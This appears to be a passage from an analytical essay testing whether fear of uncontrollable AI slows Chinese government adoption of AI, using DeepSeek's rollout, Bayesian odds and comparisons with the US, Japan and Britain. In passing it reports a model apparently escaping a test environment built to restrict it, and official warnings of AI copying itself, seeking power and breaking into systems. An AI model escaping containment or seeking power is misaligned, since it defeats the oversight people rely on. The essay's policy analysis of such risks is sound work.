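$$(p - q)L > B$$

When $q$ is larger than $p$, a frightened ruler should deploy AI faster than a relaxed one, because the high stakes that were supposed to make autocrats cautious become a reason to hurry.

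The months after ChatGPT are the best test of the two explanations. If fear of capable AI drove Chinese policy, a sudden jump in what AI could do should have led to tighter control. Singer and Sheehan say it led to looser control, because the jump had happened in America. A defender of the fear claim could fairly answer that the rules, though softer than the draft, were still highly burdensome and tightened control compared with 2022, since they covered a kind of product that had barely existed a year earlier.

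The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is also weaker evidence than it looks that fear of uncontrollable AI makes an autocracy slow to use it. It mainly targeted private companies and what they showed to the public. Zhejiang's police had built their Police Cloud before the crackdown, and the Shanghai town of Zhangjiang sought automated street enforcement soon after it. The leadership could distrust Alibaba's control of AI while wanting more AI under its own control.

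By late 2026 the two explanations again led to different predictions. American companies were ahead, which on Singer and Sheehan's account should keep Beijing fairly permissive, but official warnings about AI had become much more alarming. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, said openly that it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI improving itself "a very plain idea". If the Party were acting on the danger that *Qiushi* described, projects like these would be obvious ones to restrict first.

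## Does the rush to adopt DeepSeek contradict that claim?

At first sight it does. Suzhou and Longgang announced their systems within about three weeks of R1's release, and dozens of governments had followed by early March 2025. Police in Chengdu and Weiyuan connected the model to their own data or platforms in February. Local leaders had been urging their subordinates to use the model for months before the central government issued its first rule specifically on large models in government, in October.

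Beijing was also aware of the danger. In August 2024, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety concerns had moved up its list of priorities, though they remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The regulator published its first safety framework the next month. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters reporting, the framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself and seek power, and did not rule out that it could compete with humans for control. R1 came out four months later, and the regulator did nothing in public to stop local governments from installing it.

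One case of rapid adoption can't refute a claim about what autocracies tend to do. But China is the country Tegmark and Musk had in mind, so the claim would be seriously weakened if it failed there. Its defenders have several replies, most of which are partly true.

### The tools only gave advice

R1 only wrote text, and a ruler who dreads AI that acts on its own might still be happy for clerks to draft circulars with a chatbot. This is a good answer for February 2025, because very little of what offices installed then could do anything without a person.

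This argument is weaker against Harari's version of the fear, in which a ruler loses power to whoever filters his information. Futian's arbitration system proposed the sums before staff checked them, and Guiyang was building a system to answer questions for the city's leaders. On Harari's account, an autocrat should worry about both uses, even though the machines don't make the decisions.

Democracies also commonly keep AI in an advisory role. CAICT's 2023 review found that governments with rules on generative AI all barred officials from using it directly to make public decisions. Canada did so because it could not guarantee that such decisions would be transparent, accountable and fair. Since Canada's government did this without a dictator's fears, Beijing's insistence on a "supportive" role is weak evidence that Beijing has those fears.

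Futian moved on to agents 13 months after introducing its first DeepSeek accounts. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist at the company that developed the agents, told China Daily that they had long-term memory and were good at "self-learning to achieve exponential growth in capability". He also said that government departments across the country were asking for the company's products. He has an interest in promoting those products, and "exponential" is very probably an exaggeration. But he would have little reason to advertise self-learning to customers who were terrified of software they could not control.

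Central policy has moved in the same direction. On 2 December 2026, authorities led by the housing ministry promised to support the use of large models and AI agents in running cities, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026). They want flagship projects finished by 2030 and encourage local authorities to seek venture capital to help fund them.

A defender of the claim can still point out that Futian's AI agents sort complaints and check licence applications, and don't arrest anyone. That is true, but it narrows the claim from fear slowing an autocracy's use of AI in general to fear slowing only autonomous AI in coercive roles, such as policing and prisons. The rush to adopt DeepSeek tells us little about the narrower claim, because the best-documented police uses were looking up laws and answering residents' questions.

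### Local officials made the choice

The claim is about what rulers such as Xi fear, but local officials chose to adopt DeepSeek in Suzhou. A mayor choosing a chatbot is probably thinking about promotion or shorter queues, and has no reason to imagine that it will bring down the Party.

The central government could have stopped him, though. Outlook India reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August. In March 2026 the authorities moved against OpenClaw on office computers, which Bloomberg Law described as "acting swiftly". Between these two episodes, DeepSeek spread through government offices for eight months, and there is no public record of a comparable order against it.

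Failing to stop something is weaker evidence than ordering it, since a central government can be slow to notice what its cities are doing. But it is hard to believe that the central government was slow to notice the rush to adopt DeepSeek. Xi met DeepSeek's founder during the rush, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summed up the ambition of the State Council's August plan as AI assistants in most aspects of life, from factory equipment to municipal services.

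Local governments do sometimes get ahead of Beijing, as they did when districts competed to promote OpenClaw. According to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), six districts published draft subsidies for it within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) per recipient. On 14 March, three days after the reports of the notices, Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software for free. KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* says that local governments were promoting it despite repeated public security warnings from central agencies.

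This pattern makes it more believable that the ruler was afraid and his officials hurried anyway. But the claim is still wrong, because it is about how quickly autocratic states would deploy AI. If fear at the top doesn't slow the districts, the state as a whole deploys AI quickly.

### Much of it was for show

Some offices bought a machine, announced it and probably used it very little. A defender of the claim can say that a good part of the rush was not deployment, because an unused server threatens no one. This reply deserves some weight, especially for the small offices that bought preloaded machines.

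But officials show off what they expect their superiors to like. If a city's leaders had believed that the Party's top ranks were frightened of AI, it would have been sensible to wait or experiment quietly. Instead, they put out press releases with the model's name and the number of digital employees. *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance*, the China Brief article that called some of this symbolic, also compared the two central policies that local officials had to balance. It said in spring 2025 that using AI for social governance got much more attention from the media, the public and central leaders than keeping AI under human control did.

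Officials can misjudge their superiors. If they did so in February 2025, they seem to have faced few consequences, since the 2025 Guidelines set no penalties.

### Beijing kept control by other means

Local hosting and political filtering let the authorities feel in charge of the model. They had reason to feel that way about leaks and forbidden answers, but neither measure addressed loss of control. For example, training a model to repeat the official position on Taiwan does not make it less likely to delete the wrong files when it has access to them.

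Local hosting helps a little, and for a text model like R1 it was more than enough. More recent models are harder to contain. Researchers said in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute built to restrict it. Local hosting is also what a careful IT department does under any kind of government. According to CAICT, the US General Services Administration, which runs buildings, purchasing and technology for the federal government, had required local deployment and special authorisation for generative AI tools by 2023.

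The later decision to have counties use higher governments' models looks more like a response to fear. The Cyberspace Administration of China's stated reasons include preventing "safety and security risks due to 'fragmentation'", which a defender of the claim can fairly cite. But the same document also lists wasted resources, duplicated construction and "model silos". The translator's note explains that the Chinese word 安全 covers protection from both accidents and attackers, so it is unclear which danger the phrase refers to. Centralising also need not reduce use, because a poor county that could never have afforded the full R1 can now use a large model through its province.

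### Putting odds on it

Each of these replies is reasonable alone, but together they leave almost nothing that could count against the claim. To contradict it, an autocracy would have to deploy AI that acts without a person, on the ruler's own orders, with heavy daily use, on machines the state does not control, and without regulating it afterwards. No government is likely to do all of that, whether it is frightened or not, so the claim defended this way doesn't predict anything.

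Bayes' rule shows what the rescue costs. Let $H$ be the fear claim and $E$ the evidence, here a rush like the one in 2025. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Both rows start from even odds.

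| Version of the claim | Chance of a rush if it is true | Chance of a rush if it is false | Odds after a rush | Odds after no rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: fear slows all AI use | 10% | 80% | 1 to 8 | 9 to 2 |
| Narrow: fear slows only autonomous AI in coercive roles | 70% | 80% | 7 to 8 | 3 to 2 |

Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance beforehand should now give the broad claim about 11% and the narrow claim about 47%. The estimate for the narrow claim changes little because that claim implies little about chatbots in district offices.

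The last column shows the drawback of that safety. If Chinese governments had ignored DeepSeek, the broad claim would have gained a lot of support and the narrow one not much. As a defender adds exceptions, the two probabilities in a row get closer together. Once they are equal, what China does no longer affects the odds.

The 72 governments in Zhiding's count watched each other and answered to the same leadership, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 72. Applying the factor of one eighth again for each government would therefore be a mistake.

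The result also depends on the reader's starting odds. Somebody who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the broad claim would end at 9 to 8, still slightly in favour. It also depends heavily on the 80% guess about how often a state without any special fear would have rushed in the same way. The obvious way to check that guess is to look at other governments.

### Slow compared with whom?

According to a CAICT review, 18 countries and regions had used large models in government by October 2023. Most were democracies, although the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Cambodia were included. Nine countries had issued rules for using the models in government. China, which the review treated separately, had no rules specifically for government use.

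The criteria for that list were loose. Denmark and Britain qualified because the Danish prime minister and the British chancellor had each used ChatGPT to write a speech. By that standard China qualified too, since Futian had released a model for government work that July. The number of countries is therefore less informative than a few particular cases.

China's adoption of DeepSeek looks less rapid next to Japan's adoption of ChatGPT. A survey by the AI research company Goatman in August 2023, cited by CAICT, found that ChatGPT was in use in more than half of Japan's 47 prefectures, the top tier of its local government. ChatGPT had then been out for about nine months. By Zhiding's count, roughly a fifth of China's provincial and prefecture-level governments had adopted DeepSeek by early March 2025. That was only seven weeks after R1 came out, but 27 months after ChatGPT did.

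The two counts measure different things. Japanese officials mostly paid for a ready-made service, which is easier than running a model on a government cloud, and a prefecture may have counted as a user even if only a handful of staff had accounts. Some Chinese governments had also used other models before DeepSeek. Even so, China's local governments appear to have started late and then adopted all at once.

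The delay before 2025 gives the fear claim some support. The regulator's rules held back public chatbots in 2023, and no Chinese city was going to run its hotline on an American company's service. But the quality and price of Chinese models could also explain the delay. They were weaker than American ones until R1, and the good ones cost money. When a strong free model appeared, local governments adopted it almost immediately. If fear had been the main obstacle, a better model should have made them more nervous.

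The United States is a closer match in time. The GSA issued its first policy on generative AI in June 2023. In March 2025 it gave its own chatbot to about 1,500 workers, and then encouraged its entire staff to test it. According to *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), which relies on reporting by Wired, the tool had been in development for months when Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, greatly accelerated it. FedScoop quoted a statement that compared the opportunity to giving every worker a personal computer.

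Shenzhen opened R1 to all its agencies on 16 February 2025, and the usage records of the GSA, an American federal agency, for its own tool begin on 21 March. Both opened an assistant to all their staff within five weeks of each other, under political pressure to look modern. On this comparison, the autocracy was less cautious. Shenzhen's system covered a whole city government, while the GSA had about 11,500 employees. The Americans had written their rules 21 months before the launch, whereas Beijing wrote its guidelines eight months after the first systems appeared.

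The GSA also published usage figures, which the Chinese cities did not. Its evaluation, *Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs* (2025), found that 3,959 employees, about 35%, tried the chatbot in its first five weeks. The median user entered six prompts, and only 2% of staff used it every day. If the 20,000 civil servants with access to Longgang's system behaved the same way, about 7,000 tried it and 400 used it daily.

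Low use of a Chinese system would be poor evidence that officials were afraid of it, and it wouldn't necessarily mean that the announcement was hollow. A new office chatbot can go unused even when nobody is afraid of it. Most GSA employees ignored a tool that their own agency had built and promoted, and those who answered the survey complained about inaccurate content, poor output and a bad fit with their existing work.

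The British evidence in the CAICT review is more about rules than speed. Britain's June 2023 guidance required civil servants to register for AI services with a government email address and get approval from a senior security or data officer. The Cabinet Office sorted uses into general ones such as summarising, specialist ones such as writing code, and inappropriate ones. On paper, these rules were stricter than any that the first DeepSeek adopters in China described, except possibly Futian's.

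None of these cases closely resembles the Chinese rush, in which dozens of governments adopted one product within weeks, so the 80% in the example is probably too high. If a state without special fear had only a 40% chance of producing such a rush, the odds on the broad claim would fall to 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 8, which still counts against it. A defender could reply that the 10% for a frightened state is also too low, because such a state might wait two years for a domestic model and then move quickly. At 30% against 40%, the odds would be 3 to 4 and the rush would hardly count as evidence, but the claim would no longer be about slowness.

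### Steering instead of slowing

The rush to adopt DeepSeek fits better with the idea that fear determines which AI an autocracy uses and where, but has much less effect on how fast it adopts AI. On this reading, a fearful government quickly adopts systems that are domestic, politically filtered and hosted on its own machines, and holds back others.

The events of summer 2023 fit the claim. Companies were keeping chatbots from the public until the regulator's rules took effect in August, but Futian released its model for officials in July. The technology was much the same in both cases, and only the intended users differed. Similarly, the notices of March 2026 warned against using OpenClaw on office devices while Futian ran its own version on a government network. The software came from abroad in both cases, which suggests that the authorities care more about controlling the machine it runs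 on than about where it was made.

Chan (2026) supports the same reading in *China is scared of AI*, arguing that policymakers worry most about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders or a mass movement that could topple the Party. Chinese AI companies think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. If so, fear of uncontrollable AI has so far given them little reason to keep local governments such as Suzhou's from using chatbots.

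Official concern has grown, but the push for adoption has continued. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the cyberspace regulator, warned of advanced models losing control and breaking into real systems during tests. She also said that AI's unreliability and opacity were "severely constraining" its large-scale use in settings with little tolerance for error, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Her second remark is among the better official evidence for the narrow claim, although the unreliability she described would also limit AI use in a democracy.

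Later that month China published a third version of its safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and the possibility of self-improving AI. In the same period its foreign ministry criticised the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to lock in America's lead, according to a Guardian report carried by the Greek news site Enikos. The housing ministry's guidelines promoting AI agents followed in December. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Through these measures, the government is trying to set the terms on which it uses AI while expanding that use.

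Those disputes are mostly about developing new models, not using existing ones in offices. Reluctance to slow down is also not unique to autocracies. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find more scepticism than outright rejection in China's technology and policy circles, and compare it with the reaction in the United States.

Democracies also steer which AI tools their agencies use. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security banned civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on them, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*. One of its reasons was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, which is a good reason to avoid the company's app but gives little reason to avoid a copy of the model running on an American machine. The ban resembles the OpenClaw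 notices, and it would be implausible to explain it by an American president's fear of losing power to AI.

Some of the steering in China probably wasn't a response to fear either. Singer and Sheehan note that regulation and censorship had long shielded the Chinese market from the main Western competitors, so a city choosing a model in 2025 was mostly choosing among Chinese ones. R1 was free, famous and easy to run locally, so even an official with no anxieties might have picked it.

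The view that adoption is being steered still explains more of the record than the view that it is being slowed, because it accounts for the rush as well as the restrictions. Steering does cause some delays, since a county that must wait for its province's platform gets its chatbot later than one that buys a server, but nobody has measured how much later.

Steering may also leave a ruler exposed to the danger Harari warned about, which is systems that filter information for people in power. A province that sends every county's questions through one approved model should have fewer leaks and fewer forbidden answers, but that model could then influence what officials in every county read about the same subject. Dozens of mismatched local chatbots would be harder to turn into such a filter than one good central one.
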